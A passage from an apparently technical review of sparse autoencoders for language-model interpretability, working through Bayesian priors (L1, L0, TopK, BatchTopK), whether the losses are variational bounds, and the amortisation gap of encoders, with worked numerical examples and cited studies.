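All three rows describe the same distribution of activations, but the MAP threshold moves from 0.26 to 0.41 while the threshold based on probability stays at 0.38. Fixing the columns at length one stops anyone from rescaling the latents, but measuring the activations themselves in different units would still change the penalty.

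The probability in the table's last column comes from integrating over the possible values of the active latent. When the slab is wide compared with the noise, the integral replaces −ln β in the charge with −ln(2.51βσ), where 2.51σ is the area under the curve exp(−z²/2σ²). Changing the latent's units changes β and σ by inverse factors, so βσ stays the same. If the dictionary column does not have unit length, σ is divided by its length. This is the volume term from dictionary learning, applied here to the choice of which latents are active.

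Castillo and colleagues derive the general version for overlapping columns. They approximate the posterior by a mixture of Gaussians, one for each plausible support. The weight of each Gaussian is the product of the prior probability of the support, a factor proportional to β for every active latent, a determinant that accounts for column overlap, and a factor that increases with the quality of the fit. The Gaussians are centred on the ordinary least-squares estimates, without shrinkage, as long as β is small, but the shrinkage bias returns when β is as large as in the lasso.

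Castillo and colleagues also prove that such posteriors recover a sparse vector at close to the best possible rate, provided that the columns in use are not too close to linearly dependent and the prior penalises large supports strongly enough. Under slightly stronger conditions, the posterior avoids adding unnecessary latents to a correct support. These priors improve on the exponential prior by controlling the number of active latents separately from their sizes. However, there are many possible supports to consider, and the methods they surveyed in 2014 could handle only hundreds or thousands of coefficients, far fewer than the latents in a large autoencoder.

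### TopK and BatchTopK

To sample from the prior of Castillo and colleagues, one draws the number of active latents, then picks a support of that size at random, then draws the values. TopK corresponds to the special case in which the number is always k and the slab (the density of the non-zero values) is flat. Girrbach and Akata get the same prior by replacing their compound Poisson-Gamma density with a constant on codes that have exactly k non-zero latents.

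For k = 64 and m = 16,384, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible supports, all equally probable. The most probable code is the one with the lowest squared error among all codes with 64 active latents. There is no penalty weight to choose, and neither σ² nor the scale of the slab affects which code is most probable. Changing the units of all latents together adds the same amount to the negative log probability of every allowed code, so TopK avoids the problem with ln β.

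A flat slab that extends to infinity is not a probability distribution, because its density cannot integrate to one. It can still be used to rank codes, but drawing a sample or calculating p(x) requires an upper limit B on the values of the active latents. With exactly k active latents, this limit adds −k ln B to log p(z). It adds the same amount to log p(x) if the allowed range is wide enough to contain all the plausible codes. Therefore, B affects which of two TopK autoencoders with different k has the higher likelihood, but training does not determine B.

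TopK fixes the number of active latents, while a spike-and-slab prior with the same average lets it vary. If each of 16,384 latents is independently active with probability 1/256, the number of active latents has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 8. An activation with 80 active latents is unusual under this prior, but impossible under a TopK prior with k = 64.

BatchTopK restores the variation in the number of active latents because its constraint applies to a batch of n activations rather than to each one. Under the matching prior, the nk active positions are drawn at random from nm. In a large batch, the number of active latents for any one activation has practically the same distribution as under the independent prior, again with a standard deviation of about 8 in this example. BatchTopK and the L0 penalty therefore correspond to nearly the same prior. The L0 penalty fixes how much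 each active latent adds to the loss and lets the average number of active latents adjust, whereas BatchTopK does the reverse.

A trained BatchTopK autoencoder may show much more variation than this, because the constraint allows any division of the nk active latents among the activations. Some activations could use 20 latents and others 200, which would be strong evidence against a prior in which the latents are active independently.

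### Whether a penalty determines a prior

The formula at the beginning of the section assumes that the code is a MAP estimate. In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (2011), Rémi Gribonval pointed out that the code that minimises squared error plus a penalty may instead be a posterior mean, the average of the latents under the posterior. He shows that, for denoising with Gaussian noise, every prior has a penalty for which this is true, and that this penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of the prior.

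For one latent with a unit column, let ψ(y) be the posterior mean when the component along the column is y. (Tweedie's formula, which *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) uses to connect posterior means with penalties, gives ψ(y) as y plus σ² times the slope of ln p(y).) Because ψ always increases with y, each value z of the posterior mean comes from a single y, which we can write as ψ⁻¹(z). Now choose a penalty φ with slope

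φ′(z) = (ψ⁻¹(z) − z)/σ²

The function (y − z)²/2σ² + φ(z) reaches its minimum where z + σ²φ′(z) = y. Substituting φ′(z) = (ψ⁻¹(z) − z)/σ² gives ψ⁻¹(z) = y, so the minimum is at z = ψ(y), the posterior mean.

The two-value prior from the small generative model shows how misleading such a penalty can be. The latent is 0 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and σ² = 0.5. The posterior mean is

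ψ(y) = 2/(1 + 9 exp(4 − 4y))

This formula gives a penalty φ that is 1.41 higher at z = 1 than at z = 0, and 2.20 higher at z = 2. The latent is never 1, but reading exp(−φ) as the prior would imply that values near 1 are about twice as common as values near 2. The penalty is low at 1 because the posterior mean passes through 1 when the data leave the latent's two possible values equally likely.

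*Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?* extends the result from denoising to general linear problems, including codes built from a fixed dictionary of overlapping columns.

However, penalties that produce exact zeros, such as L1 and L0, give codes that cannot be posterior means, at least with Gaussian noise. The slope of ψ is the posterior variance divided by σ², which is positive for every prior that allows more than one value. The posterior mean therefore cannot stay at zero over a range of y, whereas the soft threshold and the L0 threshold both do. Gaussian noise is an assumption that a squared-error term does not prove, as *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* shows with explicit counterexamples.

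Gribonval and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, that L1 minimisation can do poorly even when its supposed prior is true. They consider recovering N independent Laplace values from fewer than N random linear measurements without noise. Even an estimator that knows in advance which values are the largest needs about 0.7N measurements to reduce the relative squared error to 10%. With fewer than about 0.15N measurements, ordinary least squares, which is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, beats every sparse method.

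An autoencoder faces a similar problem, with d measurements and m unknown latents. The limit of 0.15 corresponds to about seven latents per dimension. The largest dictionary Bricken and colleagues trained has 256 latents per dimension, where least squares would still have a relative squared error of 99.6%, so no method would recover the code if the latents were Laplace. The comparison is loose, because trained columns are not random and latents cannot be negative, but it means good recovery by an L1 method would be evidence against the Laplace prior.

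L1 recovers vectors that are sparse or have a few entries much larger than the rest. A spike-and-slab prior with a small π produces such vectors, and for exactly sparse vectors the success of L1 does not depend on how the non-zero values are distributed. For priors without a spike, it depends on the tails. Gribonval and colleagues prove that L1 recovery becomes perfect in the limit of many unknowns if the values have infinite variance, and that least squares does better than L1 at low sampling rates if their fourth moment is finite, as it is for the Laplace distribution. They therefore attribute the success of L1 to both the penalty's corner at zero and the compressibility of the data. An L1 penalty may thus be good for finding codes drawn from a spike-and-slab prior, even though it does not describe that prior.

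### How often latents are active

All four priors treat the latents alike. The L1 prior has one β for all of them. The L0, TopK and BatchTopK priors allow latents to be inactive, but every latent has the same probability π of being active.

Measured frequencies are far from equal. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on the final layer of language models designed for document search. They treated each latent as a word in an artificial vocabulary and counted how often it occurred in a large collection of web passages. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the word of rank r occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common word. A group of latents at the top of the ranking were active almost everywhere, and below them frequency fell less steeply with rank than it does for real words.

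We can estimate the size of the mismatch by assuming that the frequencies per token follow Zipf's law exactly, except that the most common latent is always active. To keep the average at 16 active latents, the latent of rank r > 1 must be active with probability 1.5/r. The table compares the penalty ln((1 − π)/π) with its value for a shared π of 16/32,768.

| Latent | Probability of being active | Cost (nats) |
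|---|---|---|
| Rank 10 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Rank 100 | 0.015 | 4.2 |
| Rank 16,384 | 0.00009 | 9.3 |
| Rank 32,768 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| Any latent, with a shared π | 0.0005 | 7.6 |

With the noise and slab used earlier (σ = 0.1, β = 1), the probability that a latent is active would pass one half at about 2.6σ for the tenth most common latent and at 4.9σ for the rarest. A shared π puts both thresholds at 4.3σ, so it would miss many weak occurrences of common latents and accept too many false occurrences of rare ones.

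The shared π also makes the observed supports less probable. If latents were independent with the Zipf frequencies, the average negative log-probability of a support would be about 89 nats under the correct prior and 138 under the shared one. The difference of 49 nats per activation comes entirely from ignoring differences in how often latents are active. A generative model could avoid this loss by giving each latent its own π, estimated from how often that latent is active.

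When a latent is active more than half the time (π > 1/2), ln((1 − π)/π) is negative. It is −2.2 nats for a latent that is active on 90% of tokens. If the slab scale adds nothing to the penalty, the prior then favors activity, which no L0 penalty with a positive λ can do. A latent active on 90% of tokens behaves more like a variable-strength part of the offset b than like a feature that is usually absent.

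These measurements come from search models, and Clavié and colleagues were more interested in passages than in single tokens. If they counted a latent once per passage, the counts would understate how much the most common latents differ in frequency. In passages of 100 tokens, for example, a latent active on one token in ten and one active on every token would both appear in nearly all passages. The group of almost universal latents may therefore be partly an effect of how latents were counted.

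There is still reason to expect unequal frequencies in other language models. Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort the latents by what activated them, and about a third responded to particular words, such as "bridge" or "normal". A latent that detects a word is active about as often as the word occurs, and word frequencies are roughly Zipfian. A shared π could be right for these latents only if their words were equally common.

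Frequencies give no information about the shape of the slab, which describes a latent's values when it is active. If the slab is exponential, these values have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the smallest values are the most common. This is harder to test on encoder outputs because thresholding removes the small values. For an exponential distribution with little noise, subtracting the threshold from the values that exceed it gives another exponential with the same rate, so the outputs of an L1 autoencoder should still have a standard deviation close to their mean. JumpReLU does not subtract its threshold, so one would have to subtract it before making the comparison. A flat slab gives no comparable prediction until one chooses its upper limit, which the training loss does not determine.

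## Whether the loss is a variational bound

Fitting the dictionary, the noise and the prior together requires log p(x) or a substitute, such as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). If the autoencoder's loss were the negative of such a bound, lowering it would raise a lower bound on log p(x), which lowering a MAP loss is not guaranteed to do.

### The evidence lower bound

Let q(z|x) be any distribution over codes that stands in for the posterior. Bayes' rule gives log p(x) = log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log p(z|x) for every code z. Adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and then averaging over codes drawn from q, gives

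log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] + E[log p(z)] − E[log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where E is the average under q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is never negative, so the other three terms together cannot exceed log p(x). Those three terms are the ELBO:

- The expected reconstruction, E[log p(x|z)], is high when codes drawn from q reproduce the activation well.
- The expected log prior, E[log p(z)], is high when those codes are common under the prior.
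- The entropy of q, −E[log q(z|x)], grows as q spreads over more codes.

The divergence is the gap between the bound and log p(x), and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls it the tightness of the bound. The divergence is zero only if q is the exact posterior.

In the two-latent model with four possible codes, suppose q puts all its probability on the most probable code, (2, 0). The entropy of q is then zero, and the ELBO is log 0.0151, or −4.19. The true value of log p(x) is −3.65, and the gap of 0.54 is the divergence calculated earlier for this q. The MAP objective is therefore a valid but loose bound when the number of codes is finite.

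### Why a single code gives no bound

The argument fails for continuous latents. *Brain-like variational inference* presents the usual claim that sparse coding maximises an ELBO with a Laplace prior and a Dirac delta (a distribution concentrated on one point) as the approximate posterior. A deterministic encoder seems to fit this description, with f(x) as the point. Wipf (2023) observes in *Marginalization is not Marginal* that the expected reconstruction term then becomes the error of an ordinary autoencoder. The expected log prior becomes the L1 penalty. But the ELBO also includes the entropy of the approximate posterior, which is minus infinity for a single point in a continuous space.

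We can see this by narrowing q step by step. Suppose one latent has a unit column perpendicular to the others and an exponential prior with β = 1. Let σ = 0.1, and let the activation's component along the column be 1. The exact log density of that component is −1.00. Let q be uniform on an interval of width s around the latent's most probable value, 0.99.

| Width s | Expected reconstruction | Expected log prior | Entropy | ELBO |
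|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.79 | −0.99 | 0.00 | −3.78 |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | −0.99 | −1.05 | −1.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | −0.99 | −2.30 | −1.96 |
| 0.01 | 1.38 | −0.99 | −4.61 | −4.22 |
| 0.001 | 1.38 | −0.99 | −6.91 | −6.52 |

Narrowing the width below 0.1 hardly improves the reconstruction, while each tenfold narrowing lowers the entropy by another 2.30 nats. Velychko and colleagues conclude that the ELBO of a point mass is not finite and so cannot serve as a learning objective. For a discussion, they refer to *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders* by Geadah, Barello and colleagues.

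Training can ignore the entropy because it is the same for every dictionary and every encoder output, but the remaining terms do not form a bound. In the example, the sum of the two finite terms approaches 1.38 − 0.99 = 0.39, well above the true value of −1.00.

### A posterior of fixed width

A small change to q gives a finite bound without changing the loss. The encoder stays deterministic, but q is a uniform distribution on a box instead of a point mass. Each latent zⱼ is independently uniform between fⱼ and fⱼ + s, with the same width s for every latent and activation. The prior is exponential with rate β, and every column of W has length one.

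The three parts of the ELBO are then easy to calculate. Each latent has mean fⱼ + s/2 and variance s²/12. The variance of a latent adds s²/12 times the squared length of its column to the expected squared error, so with unit columns the total addition is ms²/12. The expected reconstruction is therefore

−‖x − b′ − Wf‖²/2σ² − ms²/24σ² − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

where b′ = b + (s/2) Σⱼ wⱼ absorbs the shift of s/2 in every latent. The expected log prior is m log β − β Σⱼ fⱼ − mβs/2, and the entropy is m log s. Adding the three gives

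ELBO = −‖x − b′ − Wf‖²/2σ² − β Σⱼ fⱼ − (d/2) log(2πσ²) + mC

C = log(βs) − βs/2 − s²/24σ²

Only the first two terms depend on the dictionary, the offset or the encoder. Multiplying them by −2σ² gives the L1 autoencoder's loss, with λ = 2σ²β as in the MAP derivation and b′ as the decoder's offset. The L1 loss is therefore a variational bound, up to its sign, a scale factor and a constant. The bound holds for any encoder with non-negative outputs, even one that fails to find the most probable code, though a poor encoder makes it looser.

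Under this reading, the encoder output is the lower edge of the latent's range, so an output of zero means that the latent lies somewhere between 0 and s. No latent is ever exactly zero, which agrees with the exponential prior. The trained decoder's offset also differs from the generative model's. Anyone drawing samples from the model would first have to subtract s/2 times the sum of all the decoder columns from the trained offset.

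The derivation requires columns of length one. If their lengths can vary, the ELBO contains the term −(s²/24σ²) Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖², which the loss lacks. Doubling every column and halving every latent lowers the loss, because it halves the penalty. In the bound, the same change quadruples the magnitude of the extra term, from 0.42 to 1.68 nats per latent at σ = 0.1 and a box width of s = 0.32. Weighting the penalty by column length, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), avoids the problem. The weighted loss equals the loss with unit columns once each latent is multiplied by its column's length, so it is also a bound.

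The bound also depends on the shape of q. A Gaussian q always puts some probability on negative latents, where a one-sided prior has zero density, so the expected log prior is minus infinity however narrow the Gaussian is. A Laplace prior makes the bound finite, but the average of |z| under a Gaussian is not |f|, so the penalty is not exactly L1.

In *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization*, Jiang and de la Iglesia (2021) trained the model of Geadah and colleagues, whose encoder outputs a variance as well as a mean for each latent. They used image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 450 latents and a Laplace prior. Many of the free columns shrank, whereas MAP training makes them grow. Of the 450 columns, 296 looked like noise and had almost no length. With columns held at length one, only 76 latents fell below the same activity threshold, and the reconstruction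 error fell from 0.0088 to 0.0077 per pixel.

Shrinking a latent's column to zero switches the latent off, so q can equal the prior for that latent without harming the reconstruction. Fixing the column at unit length prevents this, because a latent drawn from its prior would then add noise to every reconstruction. Jiang and de la Iglesia treat the shrunken columns as a training failure and judge the two models by their reconstructions and the appearance of their columns. They do not compare the bounds, and they gave the divergence from the prior a weight below one, so their objective was not strictly an ELBO. Their results therefore do not show whether the data supported 450 latents.

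### The same construction for L0 and TopK

A spike-and-slab prior gives exactly zero a positive probability, so q can put all of a latent's probability on zero at a finite cost. Let q do this for every inactive latent, and make it uniform on an interval of width s centred on fⱼ for every active one. The centred interval needs no shift in the offset, but every active latent must be at least s/2 to keep it above zero. With an exponential slab, making a latent active then lowers the bound by

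log((1 − π)/π) − log(βs) + s²/24σ² + βfⱼ

before counting any improvement in the reconstruction. This is an L0 penalty plus an L1 penalty. With a slab that is flat up to a limit B, βfⱼ disappears and −log(βs) becomes log(B/s), which leaves the JumpReLU loss. If the number of active latents is always k, all of these costs are constant, and the squared error of a TopK autoencoder is by itself a bound up to scale and constants.

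The fixed penalty no longer depends on the units of the latents, because −log(βs) replaces the −log β in the MAP penalty. At π = 1/256, σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the best width is 0.35 and the fixed penalty is 7.10 nats. A latent with a perpendicular unit column then becomes active when the activation's component along that column exceeds 0.39, close to the probability-based threshold of 0.38.

### How loose the L1 bound is

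Under the exponential prior, every latent lowers the bound, even if the encoder's output is zero. At σ = 0.1 and β = 1, C reaches its maximum of −1.73 at s = 0.32. This makes mC about −28,000 nats for 16,384 latents.

The gap to log p(x) differs from this constant, because the Gaussian normaliser −(d/2) log(2πσ²) offsets part of it and log p(x) may also be very negative. If the activations have 2,048 dimensions, the normaliser adds about 2,800 nats, and the ELBO can never exceed −25,400, since the error and the penalty can only lower it. The average of log p(x) over activations drawn from the model is minus their entropy, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. With unit columns, the variances of the 2,048 coordinates add up to m/β² + dσ², or 16,404, whichever way the columns point. The average of log p(x) is therefore at least −5,000, so the gap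 is at least 20,400 nats per activation on average, for any dictionary of this size.

Almost all of this gap comes from having more latents than dimensions. With as many perpendicular dictionary columns as dimensions, the gap is only about 0.18 nats for each clearly active latent, which comes from approximating a Gaussian by a box. With an overcomplete dictionary, the posterior is broad in the directions that leave the activation unchanged, and its latents are correlated because when one increases, others have to change to offset it. The box is narrow in every direction and treats the latents as independent.

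The earlier example of two latents that share a column is the simplest case. With σ = 0.1, β = 1 and x = 2, the exact log p(x) is −1.31, and the best box gives a bound of −3.73. Reducing the noise makes the approximation worse because the best box's width shrinks in proportion to σ. A tenfold reduction in σ lowers the bound by 2.3 nats for each latent beyond the number of dimensions, while log p(x) hardly changes.

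The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood varies with the dictionary, so it affects training. For a square m × m dictionary W with unit columns and little noise, the gap is 0.18m − log|det W|. The penalty on the box's width does not depend on the angles between columns, so the bound is biased against columns that lie close together, as MAP training is.

With more latents than dimensions, this bias can make the bound higher for the wrong dictionary. Suppose that activations in two dimensions come from a model with the columns (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where β = 1 and there is almost no noise. An alternative dictionary replaces one of the repeated columns with the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries can reproduce every activation exactly, and both have three unit columns, so the constants in the bound are equal and only the penalty differs. The latents sum to 3 on average with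 the true dictionary and to 2.56 with the alternative. The loss, and therefore the bound, is better for the alternative by 0.44 nats per activation, even though the average of log p(x) is 0.61 nats higher for the true dictionary.

### Learning the noise and the prior

The constants that training usually drops make it possible to estimate σ² and β. Setting the derivatives of the average ELBO with respect to β, σ² and s to zero gives three equations:

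1/β = average of fⱼ + s/2

σ² = (average squared error + ms²/12)/d

s² = 12σ²(1 − βs/2)

Together they determine λ = 2σ²β for a given dictionary and set of encoder outputs. For example, suppose 64 of 16,384 latents are active on average with a mean value of 1, and the squared error is 0.01 in each of 2,048 dimensions. The solution is s = 0.12, β = 15.7 and σ² = 0.020, which gives λ = 0.61. Training could alternate between this calculation and updating the autoencoder.

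A λ obtained this way is only as good as the assumed prior and posterior. With perpendicular columns, the λ in this example would subtract 0.31 from latents whose average value is 1, so the shrinkage problem remains. In addition, about half of the estimated noise variance comes from the width of the box rather than from reconstruction errors.

At the solution the ELBO simplifies. The second equation makes the expected reconstruction equal to −(d/2) log(2πeσ²), which is minus the entropy of the Gaussian noise. The first makes the expected log prior equal to −m log(e/β), which is minus the entropy of the exponential prior. Velychko and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for the standard sparse coding model with unit columns and a separate Laplace scale for each latent. If the prior scales and the noise variance are at a stationary point, meaning that small changes in them leave the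 ELBO unchanged to first order, then

ELBO = average entropy of q(z|x) − entropy of p(z) − entropy of p(x|z)

This holds for any q and any dictionary with unit columns, even before they have converged, so one can solve for the scales and the noise at each step and train everything else on the sum of entropies.

They carry this out for a Gaussian q with mean ν and covariance T, both of which can differ between activations. Write τⱼ for the standard deviation of latent j. The best prior scale is the average of |zⱼ| under q, and the best noise variance is the average expected squared error divided by d:

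1/βⱼ = average of τⱼ M(νⱼ/τⱼ), with M(a) = √(2/π) exp(−a²/2) + a erf(a/√2)

σ² = average of [‖x − Wν‖² + tr(WᵀWT)]/d

Here erf is the error function, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting these values gives an objective that depends only on W and q:

average of ½ log|2πeT| − Σⱼ log(2e/βⱼ) − (d/2) log(2πeσ²)

Variational autoencoders usually estimate such averages by drawing random codes from q, but this formula needs no sampling. Velychko and colleagues prove that it has the same stationary points as the ordinary ELBO and the same value at each of them. During training, the noise and the scales change with q, so the objective bounds the likelihood of a slightly different model at each step.

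The trace tr(WᵀWT) can depend on the angles between the columns of W. If T is diagonal, the trace involves only the column lengths, as it did for the box. If T has off-diagonal entries, q can be broad in the directions that leave the activation unchanged and narrow in the others. But a full covariance matrix for 16,384 latents would have about 134 million distinct entries for each activation.

### From the entropy objective back to L1

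With a diagonal T and its variances held fixed, the means ν minimise

(d/2) log σ² + Σⱼ log(1/βⱼ)

The first term increases with the squared reconstruction error. The second term contains the average of τⱼM(νⱼ/τⱼ), which is close to |νⱼ| when the latent is large compared with its uncertainty. Differentiating the logarithms gives the same gradient as a squared error plus a smoothed L1 penalty with weight 2σ²βⱼ on latent j. This weight has the same formula as λ in the MAP derivation, but each latent has its own weight, which changes during training.

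The separate weights penalize latents with small average values more strongly, whereas a single λ gives every latent the same weight. If one latent is active a tenth as often as another, and both have equally large values when active and little uncertainty, the rarer latent's penalty weight is about ten times as large.

Smoothing removes the corner of the L1 penalty at zero. At νⱼ = 0, the smoothed penalty equals 0.80τⱼ and has zero slope, so it does not push small means all the way to zero as L1 does. The codes contain many small values but few exact zeros.

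Velychko and colleagues also study giving the entropy of the prior a weight γ above one, which strengthens the sparsity penalty much as raising λ does. Unlike λ, γ needs no tuning, because the loss equals the variational bound (the ELBO) only when γ = 1. They therefore use larger values mainly early in training and lower γ to one over the first few epochs, which they call prior annealing.

### Experiments with the closed-form objective

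Their test with a known dictionary used 1,000 images on a 5-by-5 grid, each a sum of horizontal and vertical bars with Laplace-distributed strengths and a little noise. With ten latents and full covariance matrices, training recovered all ten bars in seven of ten runs. In the other three, some dictionary columns usually combined two bars, and the final ELBO was slightly lower. One could therefore use the ELBO to identify the failed runs without knowing the true dictionary.

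They then trained on 204,800 natural image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With 100 latents, the model eventually learned the familiar small, oriented patterns under every version of the objective. Optimising q separately for each patch gave higher bounds than using a single encoder with diagonal covariances. Giving the encoder a covariance of rank five plus a diagonal, so that it could represent some correlations, recovered part of the difference and helped more than annealing did. This is consistent with correlations in the posterior being important even when there are fewer latents than dimensions.

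Velychko and colleagues also scored a dictionary they had trained by MAP with Olshausen's original code. They normalised its columns and fitted only the means and variances of q. The ELBO was 94.7 nats per patch, compared with 103.3 for their objective without annealing and 106.2 with prior annealing. They attribute the lower score to the manually chosen sparsity weight, but the missing volume term could also have contributed, since it would affect MAP training at any λ. The comparison cannot separate these two causes. All three scores are lower bounds, so differences in tightness could also explain some of the gap.

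The results are less favourable with 400 latents, more than the 256 dimensions of a patch. At γ = 1, more than 200 of the fitted prior scales were close to zero, which suggests that about half of the latents were unused. Doubling the weight on the prior entropy produced a much richer dictionary, but the objective was then no longer the ELBO.

The unused latents could mean that image patches need no more than 200 columns, or that the approximate posterior is too restrictive. The example of two latents with a shared column shows how the second can happen. If the activations come from that model, with β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the average of log p(x) is −1.58 and the bound with independent boxes is about −3.8. A model with one latent and β = 0.5 has a higher bound, −1.87, so maximising the bound would remove a latent that helped to generate the data. With a posterior that represented the correlation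 between the two latents, the bound would not favour removing one.

Unlike squared error, an ELBO that includes all its constants penalizes additional latents, so it can provide a common scale for comparing autoencoders. But if the approximate posterior treats latents as independent, part of that penalty comes from the approximation, and this part is larger for the larger dictionary. A higher ELBO guarantees a higher minimum for log p(x), but the likelihood itself may not be higher. A fair comparison would need either a posterior flexible enough to make the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) small relative to the difference between the models, or a separate estimate of that gap.

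Averaging over a posterior may also make training easier. Wipf studies a variational autoencoder whose dictionary is known, so training learns only how strongly to use each column. The prior is Gaussian, the posterior has a full covariance matrix, and all data points share the same small support. He proves that, under certain conditions and as the noise variance goes to zero, every minimum of the objective reconstructs the data with the fewest possible latents. On the same problem, a broad class of deterministic autoencoders with sparsity penalties still has bad minima. The result does not carry over directly to language models, where the support changes from token to token and the dictionary must be learned. Some papers, including *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), train variational autoencoders on language model activations, which tests whether a posterior with its own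 width is useful there.

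## Encoders as approximate inference, and autoencoders trained on a full bound

The variational bound with a fixed-width posterior holds for any encoder, but it becomes looser when the encoder misses the best code. A standard encoder can miss it because it computes each latent from its own weighted sum of the activation, without using the other latents' values. The best value for each latent depends on the others, since overlapping decoder columns can account for the same part of an activation.

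### Competition between overlapping directions

With unit columns and an L1 penalty, the code with the lowest loss satisfies this condition for every latent j:

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼᵀ(x − b) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wⱼᵀwᵢ) zᵢ − λ/2)

The term wⱼᵀ(x − b) measures how far the activation extends along the latent's column. The sum subtracts what the other latents explain, in proportion to the overlap between columns. Evidence for one latent therefore lowers the estimate of another, an effect called explaining away. *Brain-like variational inference* derives a similar subtraction for predictive coding, a model of the brain with a Gaussian prior, and interprets it as connections between neurons in the same layer.

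The two-latent example, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1, shows how much of this a single layer can do. In the table, the first coordinate of x stays at 2 while the second increases. Encoder A is ReLU(Wᵀx − 0.5), which leaves out the subtraction. Encoder B is ReLU(W⁻¹x − 0.31), whose weights perform the subtraction.

| x | Best code | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.50, 0) | (1.50, 0.70) | (1.69, 0) |
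| (2, 0.8) | (1.09, 0.69) | (1.50, 1.34) | (1.09, 0.69) |
| (2, 1.6) | (0.49, 1.69) | (1.50, 1.98) | (0.49, 1.69) |
| (2, 2.4) | (0, 2.62) | (1.50, 2.62) | (0, 2.69) |

The activation extends equally far along w₁ in every row, but the best value of z₁ falls from 1.5 to 0 as the second latent accounts for more of the activation. Encoder A does not capture this fall at all. Encoder B is exact while both latents are active and slightly wrong when one of them is off. As the activation's second coordinate rises from zero, the best z₁ stays at 1.5 until the coordinate reaches 0.25, then falls steadily to zero at 2.25. No other choice of weights would be right everywhere, because this curve has two bends and the ReLU of a weighted sum can have only one.

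Amortised inference uses one trained encoder for every input instead of searching for each code separately. The resulting excess loss is called the amortisation gap. At x = (2, 0.8), the loss is 3.01 for encoder A and 2.09 for the best code, so the gap is 0.92. If σ² = 0.5, this makes the L1 bound 0.92 nats looser. Encoder B has no gap at this input and a gap of only 0.04 at (2, 0). Mencattini and colleagues note that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

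### How large the amortisation gap is

Encoder B depends on the inverse of W, which does not exist when there are more latents than dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that in this case no encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can recover every sparse code, even if the codes are sparse enough for a more powerful method to recover them.

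The proof uses only codes with one or two active latents. If latent j is active and latent i also becomes active, the correct output for latent j does not change, so row j of the encoder matrix V must be perpendicular to wᵢ. This holds for every pair, so all the off-diagonal entries of VW are zero. The diagonal entries must be positive, because otherwise a latent could never switch on. VW therefore has rank m, which is impossible because V has only d columns and d is smaller than m.

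The theorem rules out exact recovery of every code but does not quantify the errors. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier results in which a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right latents with high probability. In a rough calculation with 16,384 random unit columns in 2,048 dimensions and 64 active latents that all have the value 1, overlap with the other active latents disturbs each wⱼᵀx by about 0.18. A threshold of 0.7 would then miss about three of the 64 active latents and wrongly switch on about one inactive latent for every two activations. Finding the support in one pass is therefore feasible under these assumptions, but the values remain imprecise.

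O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 latents, 8 dimensions and 3 active latents per activation. They matched each true latent to an estimated one and used the average correlation between the pairs as the score. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the single-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 latents, 200 dimensions and 20 active latents. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which searches for each code iteratively, scored over 10% higher than all the encoders.

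Sparse coding may owe some of its advantage to the fact that it can output negative values. The non-zero values of the true latents come from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output them. Even if it recovered every positive value perfectly, its correlation with the true latents would be only 0.73. The comparison between encoders trained on the true codes does not have this problem, because both kinds of encoder end in the same nonlinearity.

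They also trained three methods on the 768-dimensional activations of layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents and the same L1 weight. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o write an explanation of a latent from its most activating tokens, then had a second instance use the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

| Inference method | Normalised squared error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
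|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer and ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer of 8,448 units | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer lowered both the error and the number of active latents, as a smaller amortisation gap would. But each method learned its own dictionary, so the figures reflect the quality of both the inference and the dictionary. The iterative search reached a different balance between error and sparsity, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for this scale. They also have no explanation for why the larger encoder's latents were more interpretable.

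One reason to use a simple encoder is that a stronger one might find structure that the network does not use. This is not a concern if the generative model is correct, because the dictionary and the prior determine the right code and a better encoder only approximates it more closely. The concern is more reasonable if the model is merely convenient. The network's own layers apply linear maps to activations, so the next layer may not easily be able to use a property that takes a deep encoder to detect.

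### The data geometry behind each encoder

An encoder's form also restricts which sets of activations can switch on a latent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses these sets, which it calls receptive fields. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent is active wherever one weighted sum of the activation exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK compares the latents with each other, so its receptive fields are made of pyramids that meet at a point. It can separate concepts at different angles, but it uses the same number of latents for each concept.

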